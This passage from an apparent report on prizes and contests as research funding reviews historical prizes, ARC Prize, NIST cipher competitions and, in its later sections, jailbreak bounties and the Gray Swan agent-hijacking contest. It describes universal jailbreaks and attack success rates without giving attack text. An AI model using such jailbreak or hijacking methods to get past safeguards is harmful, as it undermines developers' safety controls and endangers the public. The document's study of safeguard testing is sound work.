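Zorina Khan is far less impressed by the historical record. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) matched several thousand awards by the Royal Society of Arts, which offered cash and medals in London from 1754, with patents and biographical records. *Prestige and Profit* explains that because the society at first refused to reward anything under patent, inventors with something valuable to sell usually took a patent and ignored the prizes. In 1815 Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter, and the society gave its gold medal to somebody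 else for a small improvement on it.

The society eventually decided that its prizes had done little for industry and began lobbying for stronger patents instead. This is good evidence that a prize attracts weak entries if winners must give up something worth more than the prize. The agricultural society avoided the problem by accepting patented machines.

Khan has also studied about 20,000 entries at industrial fairs in American cities in the nineteenth century, linking them to patents and census returns. The exhibitor's wealth was the strongest predictor of a gold or silver medal, and almost all the remaining variation was unexplained. Among Britain's great inventors, an elite education doubled the chance of an award, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference. Khan concludes that the awards reflected the inventor more than the invention.

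The results on wealth and education are worrying for anyone who wants a prize to find overlooked talent. They don't prove that the judges were biased, because richer exhibitors could buy better materials and spend more time on their work. "Unexplained" also doesn't mean "random", since a judge who watched a machine working may have noticed things that the census didn't record. Still, the judges' own reasons included an exhibitor's age or disability and the neatness of the work, which have little to do with invention.

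Khan and the other economists partly answer different questions. Brunt and colleagues ask whether announcing a prize increases invention in a field, while Khan asks whether the winners deserved to win. A prize may increase invention even if the judges later choose badly, but bad choices should weaken it over time, because inventors who see that merit goes unrewarded will stop trying. The agricultural society guarded against bad choices with field trials and published reports, while many of the fairs in Khan's studies relied on the opinions of a committee.

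The findings conflict more directly on whether prizes encourage invention by people other than the winners. Brunt and colleagues found more patents among inventors who hadn't entered, and Moser and Nicholas found more patents in the winning technologies. Khan's study of the American fairs found that patents led to more invention in nearby counties but prizes did not. Both could be true, because an inventor who read about a winning machine might have lived hundreds of miles away, and a study of neighbouring counties would miss that.

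Khan also warns that exhibitions are a poor sample of a country's inventions, because distance, politics and travel costs affected who came. At the Paris exhibition of 1855, the United States had no more exhibitors than Greece. This bias limits what anyone can conclude about invention in general from the Great Exhibition, but it matters less for comparing winners and losers within that exhibition. If the juries there were as arbitrary as Khan thinks juries usually were, the comparison becomes more convincing, because the winners would have been little better than the other exhibits to begin with. The later rise in patenting would then be easier to attribute to the award.

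### How many people should compete?

A sponsor who wants one excellent result from a contest must decide how many people to admit. Economists had mostly advised admitting few, and in some models the ideal number was two, because each extra rival gives everyone less reason to work hard, as in the lottery contest. Yet sponsors often invite as many people as possible.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested both ideas on TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. Their data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems, about 15 per problem. TopCoder ran several contests on the same problem at the same time, with different numbers of rivals, so they could separate the effect of a contest's size from that of its problem's difficulty.

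Boudreau and colleagues found that adding competitors lowered scores across the whole range, as they would if everyone tried less hard. The best score held up better than the rest because each new entrant was another chance of an unusually good answer. The two effects were of similar size, so a sponsor can't ignore either.

Which effect was larger depended on how uncertain the problem was. Boudreau and colleagues measured uncertainty by the number of fields of knowledge a solution drew on. A problem from one field usually has a standard method, while one that crosses several may need a new approach. Extra competitors improved the best result on the more uncertain problems, where they also discouraged each other less, but made it worse on the more familiar ones.

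A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose each entrant's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a certain range, and that everyone tries less hard and scores 10% lower when there are ten entrants instead of two.

| Problem | Range of scores | Expected best of 2 | Expected best of 10, same effort | Expected best of 10, scores 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 to 100 | 93 | 98 | 88 |
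| Uncertain | 0 to 100 | 67 | 91 | 82 |

Eight more attempts don't make up for the lost effort on the familiar problem, because two entrants can already expect a score near the top. They far more than make up for it on the uncertain problem, where two entrants may both start badly.

Extra entrants help only if they try different approaches, so a sponsor of open-ended safety research should care more about attracting people from different backgrounds than about the number of entries.

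Of the studies described so far, the one by Boudreau and colleagues comes closest to an experiment. They didn't run the contests, but they judged that the number of rivals in TopCoder's contests varied for reasons unrelated to the result, as their method required. Brunt and colleagues had to rely on the society's rotation, and Moser and Nicholas compared winners and losers that a jury had chosen.

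Researchers agree less on how to divide the prize money. In the theory that Boudreau and colleagues summarise, a single prize suits entrants who have similar abilities and don't mind risk, while several prizes suit entrants who differ in ability and prefer to avoid risk. Kudymowa and colleagues found that no arrangement was clearly best in practice. They tentatively favour a single prize for a one-off contest and several prizes when the sponsor runs a series.

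### What reviewers have found

*The impact of innovation inducement prizes* (Gök, 2013), a review for Nesta, found that few studies measured whether prizes led to innovation at all, and that those that did rarely examined additionality. It concluded that prizes can complement other ways of supporting innovation but cannot replace them, and that a badly designed prize may do harm.

Nine years later, the evidence had hardly improved. Kudymowa and colleagues left out most of the studies Gök had reviewed because they thought the quality was too low. They found one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, Brunt and colleagues' work on farm machinery. They also cite Sigurdson, who in 2021 found no rigorous statistical study of what a large modern inducement prize had achieved beyond the immediate solution.

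The evidence on recognition prizes is stronger. Jin, Ma and Uzzi, as reported by Kudymowa and colleagues, found that scientific topics gained many more publications, citations and new researchers after somebody working on them won a prize. A separate study linked prizes to more patents in Japan in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Prizes may also have drawbacks, since other researchers found that they increasingly go to a small group of scientists and that an award can draw attention away from related work.

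Kudymowa and colleagues conclude from this evidence, with medium confidence, that prizes can spur innovation. They doubt that very large cash rewards help and advise funders to concentrate on prestige. The first conclusion seems fair, but their doubt about large rewards relies heavily on farm prizes that never came close to covering the cost of the work. Those prizes are weak evidence about a prize meant to pay for a year of computing time.

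### From short contests to years of research

Kudymowa and colleagues distinguish large prizes for breakthroughs from small, often short competitions on well-defined problems, and give TopCoder as an example of the latter. A programmer who loses a TopCoder competition has lost little and can enter again, whereas failure in a contest lasting several years can cause a team to break up.

The number of competitors is also harder to control. On TopCoder the researchers knew how many rivals each programmer faced. In XPRIZE Wildfire the field shrank from 29 teams to three, for reasons that had little to do with incentives. FireSwarm left to pursue its business. A team of high school students and drone companies also withdrew, after it failed to get approval from the American aviation regulator for its original device and had to improvise. A sponsor who wants ten serious attempts at the end of a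 long contest may need to start with far more, or help good teams stay in.

The TopCoder results are therefore most useful for small safety tasks with a clear test, such as writing a program that detects a known fault. They are less relevant to a theory that takes five years to develop, where the main difficulty may be keeping researchers paid. The farm prizes are a little closer to that case, because inventors had at least a year's notice and had to build a working machine. But those inventors could sell what they built, which many safety researchers cannot do.

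A funder could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. It could take a dozen comparable research problems, randomly choose six to carry a prize this year and leave the other six for next year, and then count the serious work on each. This would be a randomised version of the agricultural society's rotation. The funder would have to keep counting after all twelve problems had carried a prize, to find out whether the prizes had increased the total amount of research or only led people to delay work until a prize was offered.

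## Machine contests decided by a measured score

TopCoder could run thousands of contests because a computer scored every entry the same way. DARPA, Netflix and the ARC Prize Foundation applied the same idea to much harder problems, in contests that lasted months or years. These organisers relied less on juries like those Khan criticises, but they had to choose what to measure, and each measure left something out.

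### DARPA's driverless vehicles

Between 2004 and 2007, DARPA held three contests for self-driving vehicles. It wanted vehicles that could carry supplies through war zones without putting soldiers at risk. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the military's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

| Contest | Course | First prize | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | $1m | 15 | None |
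| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert in Nevada | $2m | 23 | 5, one of them over the ten-hour limit |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base in California | $2m | 11 | 6 |

In DARPA's first contest, in 2004, Carnegie Mellon University's *Sandstorm* went farthest, but covered only about 5% of the course before getting stuck on an embankment. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second contest 19 months later. Stanford's *Stanley* won in just under seven hours, 11 minutes ahead of *Sandstorm*, and all but one of the 23 vehicles got farther than *Sandstorm* had in 2004.

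The task had hardly changed since 2004, so teams could fix the faults that the first attempt had exposed. Stanford had not entered that year but could learn from other teams' faults. DARPA gave out the exact route, as a list of GPS positions, only two hours before the start, so, as in a held-out test, teams had little time to tune their vehicles to the course.

DARPA held its third contest on streets, where vehicles had to obey California traffic law among other robots and cars with human drivers. Carnegie Mellon won with *Boss*, and Stanford came second. Two robots collided at low speed, but nobody was on board, and DARPA's staff could stop any vehicle by radio. Teams could therefore fail repeatedly without the deaths that occurred in attempts to win the Orteig Prize.

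The contests also brought together people who kept working on driverless cars afterward. David Hall, who had entered the first two, built a spinning laser scanner that five of the six finishers used in 2007. Google started its driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson from the Carnegie Mellon team. A single contest would probably have done less, because teams needed a reason to stay together after the failure of 2004.

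Direct research funding also contributed to these results. DARPA had paid for research on driverless vehicles since the 1980s, much of it at Carnegie Mellon. In 1995 a van from the university steered itself for most of a trip across the United States, while its passengers worked the pedals. Thrun had taught at Carnegie Mellon before he moved to Stanford. In 2007 DARPA also gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, so the third contest combined push and pull funding.

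A commercial service took much longer. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began charging passengers in late 2018 and opened rides without a human driver to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the last contest. The military missed its 2015 goal by a wide margin. One success on a closed course was weak evidence of safety, as were the Ansari prize's two flights, and a taxi company had to find most of the money for further testing outside the contest.

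### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a better way to predict how many stars a customer would give a film. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, and asked entrants to predict 2.8 million more.

Netflix scored predictions by root mean square error. If p is a predicted rating, r the real one and N the number of ratings, the error is:

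RMSE = √(Σ(p − r)²/N)

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so one miss by two stars counts as much as four misses by one star. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9525 on the final test, and the grand prize required reducing that by 10%, to 0.8572.

Entrants submitted predictions for 2.8 million ratings. Netflix told them their score on half of the ratings, without revealing which half, and used the other half to decide the winner. Without that held-out half, a team could have submitted hundreds of slightly different entries and kept whatever happened to raise its score.

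Teams soon found that they could gain more by combining systems than by improving one. Suppose two systems each have an error of 0.87, about 8.7% lower than that of Netflix's own system, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.95. Averaging their predictions, without improving either system, reduces the error to 0.87 × √((1 + 0.95)/2), or about 0.859, which is 9.8% lower than Netflix's.

This gave rivals a reason to merge. A group from AT&T joined an Austrian team, then two Canadian engineers, and in June 2009 the combined team passed 10%. That started a 30-day final period, in which more than 30 of the remaining competitors formed a team called The Ensemble. On the half of the test with visible scores, The Ensemble finished slightly ahead. On the hidden half, the two teams tied at 10.06%, and the first team won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier.

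Some teams hid what they knew, but Netflix also offered annual progress prizes of $50,000 that required the winners to publish their methods. Two months into the contest, one entrant posted a strong method on his blog, and many teams built on it. The method represented each customer and each film with a short list of numbers and predicted a rating from how well the two lists matched.

Netflix used that kind of method, along with another from the first progress prize, but never the complete winning system. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running so many combined models on its much larger and constantly changing data. The company had also moved towards streaming. Predicted ratings mattered a good deal to customers who waited days for a DVD. Streaming customers could abandon a film after five minutes, and whether they kept watching was more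 useful evidence than a rating.

The win condition set no limit on complexity or running costs, so teams had no reason to care about either. Netflix got the accuracy it had asked for, so this was hardly gaming, but the last percentage points took almost two years and were worth little to Netflix. A safety contest that rewarded monitors only for catching more bad behaviour could likewise produce a winning monitor too slow or expensive for any company to run.

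Netflix announced a sequel in 2009 that would have used customers' ages, genders and postal codes. By then the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had shown that they could identify some people in the first dataset by comparing its anonymous ratings with public film reviews. Customers sued, the Federal Trade Commission raised concerns, and Netflix cancelled the sequel in March 2010. Contests of this kind require giving entrants a common dataset, and in this case releasing the data harmed people who had never agreed to take part.

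### How ARC Prize tries to prevent shortcuts

ARC Prize is an annual contest built on ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so memorising earlier answers should not help. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

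In 2024 the organisers offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of 100 private puzzles. Each entry had to run on one graphics chip in under 12 hours, or about seven minutes a puzzle, without internet access. This restriction kept the puzzles private and excluded commercial models, which run on their owners' computers.

The computing limit also stopped teams from winning with a large budget instead of a better idea. One 2024 system used a commercial model to write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. Chollet and colleagues estimate that such a system could reach 85%, enough to win, by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle, for a total of several million dollars. Netflix set no such limit, although its entrants relied more on adding complexity to their systems than on using more computing power.

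ARC Prize also requires winners to publish their code. In 2024 the highest-scoring team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but kept its code private, so the $25,000 first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Nobody claimed the grand prize.

MindsAI saw its score before it had to choose between publishing its method for the prize money and keeping it secret. A team in that position will publish only methods that are worth less to it than the prize. ARC Prize prevented this in 2025 by requiring teams to share their solutions before they saw their final scores. MindsAI entered again, published its code and came third. The 2026 contest added payments for teams that published partway through. Tufa Labs, an AI research group, won $25,000 this way in June and still finished first in its track in December.

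Some of the benefit of openness came without the rule. MindsAI pioneered test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. Other teams knew of the idea, built their own versions and published them. It was a substantial advance, because nobody using a fixed language model to predict the answer grid directly had scored above 11%.

The organisers also use human judges to award a prize for the best paper. In 2025 this prize was $50,000, twice the prize for the highest score. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won it with a paper on a network of only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The network solved about 8% of the second, harder set of puzzles, too few to win on score, but the judges decided that the idea was worth more than its score indicated.

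### Entries inside and outside the limits

Teams working within the contest's limits have competed informally with commercial systems not bound by them. In 2024 the organisers kept a separate ranking where entrants could spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, compared with about $10 of computing in the main contest. The top scores in the two were almost the same, despite the thousandfold difference in budget.

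The gap was wide a year later on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20, and a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30. Poetiq's system solved more than twice as many puzzles as NVARC's, at about 150 times the cost per puzzle.

Entrants then caught up much faster than one would have expected from those figures. The foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project, won $442,500 across the contest. They scored 91.25% without internet access and using open-source AI, according to their press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen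 KI ARC Prize* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games whose rules and goals the system has to discover. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. By July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same article reports that Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

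| Test | Best entry inside the limits | A leading system outside them |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2024 | 55.5% (MindsAI, not eligible to win) | 53.6% (Jeremy Berman) |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | 24.0% (NVARC) | 54% (Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro) |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 91.25% (Fields Model) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | 72.6% (Tufa Labs) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Small differences within a row mean little, because the organisers test commercial models on a separate set of hidden puzzles that may be easier or harder. Still, it is impressive that a system running offline on modest hardware could match Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2 within months. Nobody achieved the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 needed to win the $700,000 grand prize, so the prize carries over to the next contest.

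Like the longitude reward and the Ansari prize, ARC Prize drew on work that others had already funded. Many entrants start from free models that companies trained at their own expense. The two members of the team NVARC worked for the chip maker NVIDIA, which describes their entry as an adapted version of a model with 4 billion parameters. The $25,000 they won is unlikely to have been the company's motive.

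Keeping the puzzles hidden did not fully protect the test either. The private set for ARC-AGI-1 stayed the same from 2019, and by the end of 2024 teams had submitted around 10,000 entries against it. ARC Prize (2024) acknowledges that this created some risk of tuning to the test, even though nobody could read the puzzles. In 2025 the organisers noticed Gemini 3 using the benchmark's number code for colours, which their instructions had not mentioned. They concluded that the model's training data had included plenty of ARC material, and that a model that has learned the public puzzles well may do better on similar private ones. They could not tell whether Google had intended this.

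### When a score changes what people work on

The organisers were surprised in 2024 by how many well-funded startups changed their plans to work on the ARC benchmark. They knew of at least seven, and had heard from several large companies that had started internal projects. By the end of 2025, the four major AI developers they track (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) had all published ARC scores when releasing models.

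This evidence comes from people with an interest in showing that their contest matters. They don't name the seven startups or explain what those companies would have done otherwise. But the claim is plausible, partly because the contest's rules suited such companies badly. ARC Prize admits that a startup with investors has little reason to give away its code for a prize, as MindsAI's decision showed. If the startups came anyway, most of them probably wanted the score and the attention it brings, like the farm-machinery makers who valued a medal above the cash.

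Companies that care about a score also argue about how to measure it. OpenAI responded to Opus 5's result by running GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings of its own, which kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer could use, provided companies reported them and the cost, but he did not accept software built for the benchmark.

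Companies may also train for the test. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with targeted training but do not prove it, and one small test is weak evidence about a general skill.

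Kay writes in The Conversation that large prizes can attract new investment and influence the direction of research. ARC Prize encourages research towards more capable AI, and lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among its goals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can learn new skills as well as a person can. ARC-AGI-3 rewards exploring, planning and working out goals without instructions. Those skills would make an AI system more useful, but also harder to control if it pursued the wrong goal.

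The prize money is tiny compared with what the large developers spend, so it is very unlikely to have started their race. But a famous ranking adds to the rewards of leading the race, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra reward for the winner makes careful rivals take more risk. A funder who wants safer AI should therefore ask whether a team could win its contest simply by building a more capable model. If so, the contest may speed up the capabilities work that safety researchers are trying to keep pace with.

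The same influence could help a safety contest if companies wanted to publish their scores. But a new safety score would lack what ARC had before the startups changed their plans: five years, three smaller contests and a reputation as a test that large models did badly on.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to contests of this kind with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and rewarded a skill closer to safety. Teams built AI systems that found and repaired security flaws in software without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs, so it knew many of the right answers in advance. Systems scored points by producing either an input that triggered a flaw or a repair that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Repairs earned more points.

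DARPA divided its money so that small companies could afford to take part.

| Stage | Who received money | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | Seven small companies, $1m each | $7m |
| Semifinal, August 2024 | Seven finalists, $2m each | $14m |
| Final, August 2025 | First $4m, second $3m, third $1.5m | $8.5m |

DARPA paid out more than 70% of the $29.5 million before the final. Trail of Bits, a security company, received one of the first payments and eventually came second. Teams that lost in the final had already received $2 million each, whereas the losing teams in the 2005 desert race received no prize money. The drawback was that DARPA also funded some systems that did not perform very well.

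Team Atlanta, a group of university and Samsung researchers, won the final. Together the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. These are better evidence of the systems' ability than the score, because a system could have learned to recognise the kind of mistake that contest organisers tend to invent. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and set aside a further $1.4 million for teams that helped apply them to software that hospitals, utilities and similar services depend on. DARPA had good reason to pay for adoption separately, because Netflix left most of its winning system unused even though it owned the service the system was meant to improve.

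## Contests that pay people to break a system

When a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge claimed to have found a planted flaw, the organisers could check the claim by running the input that triggered it. A failure that other people can reproduce in this way proves that a system has a weakness. The organisers had no comparable test for the claim that a program had no flaws left, because a system can still have a weakness however many attacks have failed.

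Contests that pay people to break an AI system are attractive to funders because a sponsor can define a break and check whether an entrant has produced one, whereas nobody knows how to write a win condition for "this AI system is safe". These contests are also harder to game, because an entrant who makes the system fail has usually given the sponsor what it wanted.

Failed attacks are also evidence of a system's security. By the same arithmetic as for accident-free spaceflights, 3,000 hours of failed attacks are fair evidence that breaks occur less than once per 1,000 hours. But this estimate assumes that later attackers are like the earlier ones. Someone with a new idea may break the system in an afternoon and can then tell everyone else how to do it.

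### Why NIST asked outsiders for a cipher

In the 1990s NIST, the US standards agency, needed to replace DES, the cipher that protected bank transfers and much government data. A DES key has 56 binary digits, so an attacker can try all 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Smid (2021) recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that RSA Laboratories, a cryptography company, held contests to find a key this way. In 1997 thousands of computers found one in 96 days, but people disagreed about whether such an attack would be practical in most real situations. A year later a purpose-built machine took 56 hours. A third contest halved that time in 1999, and by then any organisation with enough money could break DES.

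The government had also proposed a classified cipher in 1993, along with a system that would let officials recover keys under a court order. Five invited experts found no significant risk of a shortcut attack on the cipher, but their finding persuaded few people. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the key-recovery system. Smid, who led the effort to replace DES, wonders whether a larger group of designers would have avoided the flaw.

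### The AES competition

NIST invited anyone to submit a design for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to supply the full design, working code and their own analysis of known attacks. NIST published the designs. The winning cipher had to be free to use worldwide, according to NIST's *AES Development*.

NIST had no money for outside research. It offered designers the honour of creating a government standard, and attackers good subjects for papers and dissertations. Smid admits that nobody knew whether this would be enough. Few academic cryptographers came to the first workshop, on NIST's campus, so NIST held later meetings alongside conferences they already attended.

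NIST had received 21 entries by the June 1998 deadline, of which 15 were complete. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five of the 15. NIST confirmed the attacks on two of the five and a weakness in a third. In March 1999, NIST asked people at its second conference which candidates should go forward. The five with major attacks came last, each with at least 71 votes against, while none of the other ten had more than 31.

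Experts found it much harder to rank the ciphers that nobody had broken. NIST chose five finalists and invited attacks on them until May 2000. A cipher scrambles data in repeated steps called rounds, so cryptographers attacked versions with fewer rounds to see how close they could get to breaking the full one. The figures in the table come from *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000).

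| Finalist | Rounds in the full cipher | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 32 | 21 | High |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, shortest key | 10 | 7 | Adequate |
| Rijndael, longest key | 14 | 9 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | High |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High |

Most of these attacks needed far more data or memory than a real attacker could gather. NIST took the margins into account but did not rank the ciphers by them, because a cipher that is easy to study attracts more attacks and then looks weaker than one that people have ignored. The rounds also differ. Half of those in MARS do not use the key, and if only the other 16 are counted, attackers had broken 11.

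NIST also rejected a proposal to give each cipher an overall numerical score, because people could not agree on how to weight security, speed and flexibility. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, partly because it ran well on everything from large computers to smart cards. Serpent's designers had used twice as many rounds as they thought necessary, which made their cipher slower. Earlier that year, the other four finalist teams had named Rijndael as the rival they would favour, provided it had at least 18 rounds, but NIST did not change the number of rounds.

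### Adoption as the reward

NIST could not force anyone to use its standard, but companies adopted it quickly. By 2020 NIST had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES, compared with fewer than 700 of DES over 30 years. A NIST-sponsored study estimated the net benefit at about $250 billion by extrapolating from 169 survey responses to whole industries. The 74 organisations that gave usable figures accounted for about $845 million, which is still many times what the programme cost.

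Unlike the efficient refrigerator and the *Tanager*, AES found users, because companies needed one shared cipher for their products to work together and many already looked to NIST for one. A charity cannot offer the same reward for an AI safeguard unless AI companies or governments agree in advance to use the winner.

The competition also cost NIST little because others paid for much of the work. IBM, Deutsche Telekom and the Japanese telephone company NTT entered, and universities employed many of the other designers and attackers. Cryptography already had conferences where breaking a well-known cipher could build a researcher's reputation. A new contest in a field without such conferences would probably have to pay its attackers.

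### The late break of SIKE

In December 2016 NIST began a similar process for public-key cryptography, much of which a large quantum computer could break. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST received 82 candidates and accepted 69. Two rounds of public attack cut the field to 26 and then 15. After a third round, in July 2022, NIST selected four to standardize and kept four others, including one called SIKE, for further study.

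Researchers broke SIKE the same year. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure and recommended against using it, according to *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025).

The process worked, in that NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard. NIST had classed it as an alternate in 2020, so any approval would most likely come only after another round. But SIKE had survived more than four and a half years of public scrutiny before it was broken, over twice as long as Rijndael had when NIST chose it. The time a system goes unbroken is therefore a poor guide to its security unless one also knows how many capable people were trying to break it and how well they understood the design. SIKE was the only candidate left that relied on its branch of mathematics, and Nechvatal and colleagues had warned in 2000 that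 attacks on novel techniques may take longer to develop.

In the newer process, NIST responded by choosing candidates that relied on different mathematical problems. It had earlier declined to name a backup for AES, partly because nobody could predict whether an attack that broke the winner would also break the backup. In March 2025 it selected HQC to supplement its main standard for establishing keys, so that a single breakthrough would be less likely to defeat both. The work continues, and Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* covers a further group of candidates in 2026.

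### Anthropic's two tests

AI companies run contests to test safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is a successful attempt to get past them. Most of the larger rewards are for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of questions the model should refuse.

Anthropic ran one such contest for invited entrants, then opened another to the public in February 2025. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the results of both.

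| | Private bounty | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Reward | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first to pass every question, $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the public test, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days. If Anthropic had stopped on the fifth day, it could have reported a second test in which nobody had done so. The two tests differed in several ways, so comparing them does not show that the safeguards had become weaker. One break in 3,700 hours is also about what one might expect after 3,000 hours without any.

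Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day of the public test, so it is hard to say how much the money contributed. The company eventually paid $55,000, including awards to two people who had passed every question but did not qualify for a prize. That is about $15 per hour of attack, which is low pay for skilled work, and nearly all entrants earned nothing.

Checking the breaks took judgement. Anthropic used an automated grader to decide whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, and the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions. The company then judged one of the four successful methods to be universal, one borderline and two not universal.

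The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the private bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The public test partly supports his view, since all 339 participants got past the first question. In a separate automated test, the safeguards reduced the success rate of 10,000 generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, a large improvement that still left hundreds of successful attacks. Anthropic had a reason to concentrate on methods that would help an attacker with a whole project. But a sponsor could also game such a contest by defining success strictly, then truthfully announcing that nobody broke its system while smaller failures remain.

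### OpenAI's bounty and Gray Swan's contest

OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty*, from July 2025, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of one product's biology and chemistry safeguards and $10,000 for the first team to get answers to all ten of the contest's questions using several methods. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* repeated those terms that autumn. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* reduced the number of questions to five, all on biology, and kept the $25,000 reward, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI vets entrants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers everything they find.

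In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. It may have raised the reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because too few qualified people had applied.

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs a more open contest called the Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest reopened on 20 October with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants try to hijack AI agents, systems that browse the web and act on a user's behalf. The company planned to release new scenarios weekly until 2 November. The agents work in simulated environments, and Gray Swan bars entrants who ignore an agent that starts misbehaving.

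In the first Arena contest, in September 2024, entrants broke models from every developer. Some models failed within minutes, and clever attackers could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust. His company sells testing to model developers, but his claim fits Anthropic's results.

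About 15,000 people joined the Arena's online community, and its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Open entry let this person compete, whereas a grant panel looking for security researchers would probably have overlooked them. But attacks on agents need more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, and Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to make them. A future contest could therefore produce few or no successful attacks because the good attackers have left. To interpret such a result, outsiders would need to know who took part and for how long.

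### Secrecy, hoarding and repair

NIST could publish attacks on the AES candidates because hardly anyone depended on those ciphers yet. An AI company's model may already have millions of users, and a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. That risk is a good reason to keep the method secret, but not to hide the number of entrants, the hours they worked or the number of breaks. OpenAI's agreement may also prevent an entrant from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

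Secrecy was a problem even for NIST. It wanted help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, but worried that the NSA might find a classified weakness in a candidate cipher. NIST would then have had to reject the cipher without explaining why. Smid writes that the two agencies discussed this and found no good solution, though the situation never arose.

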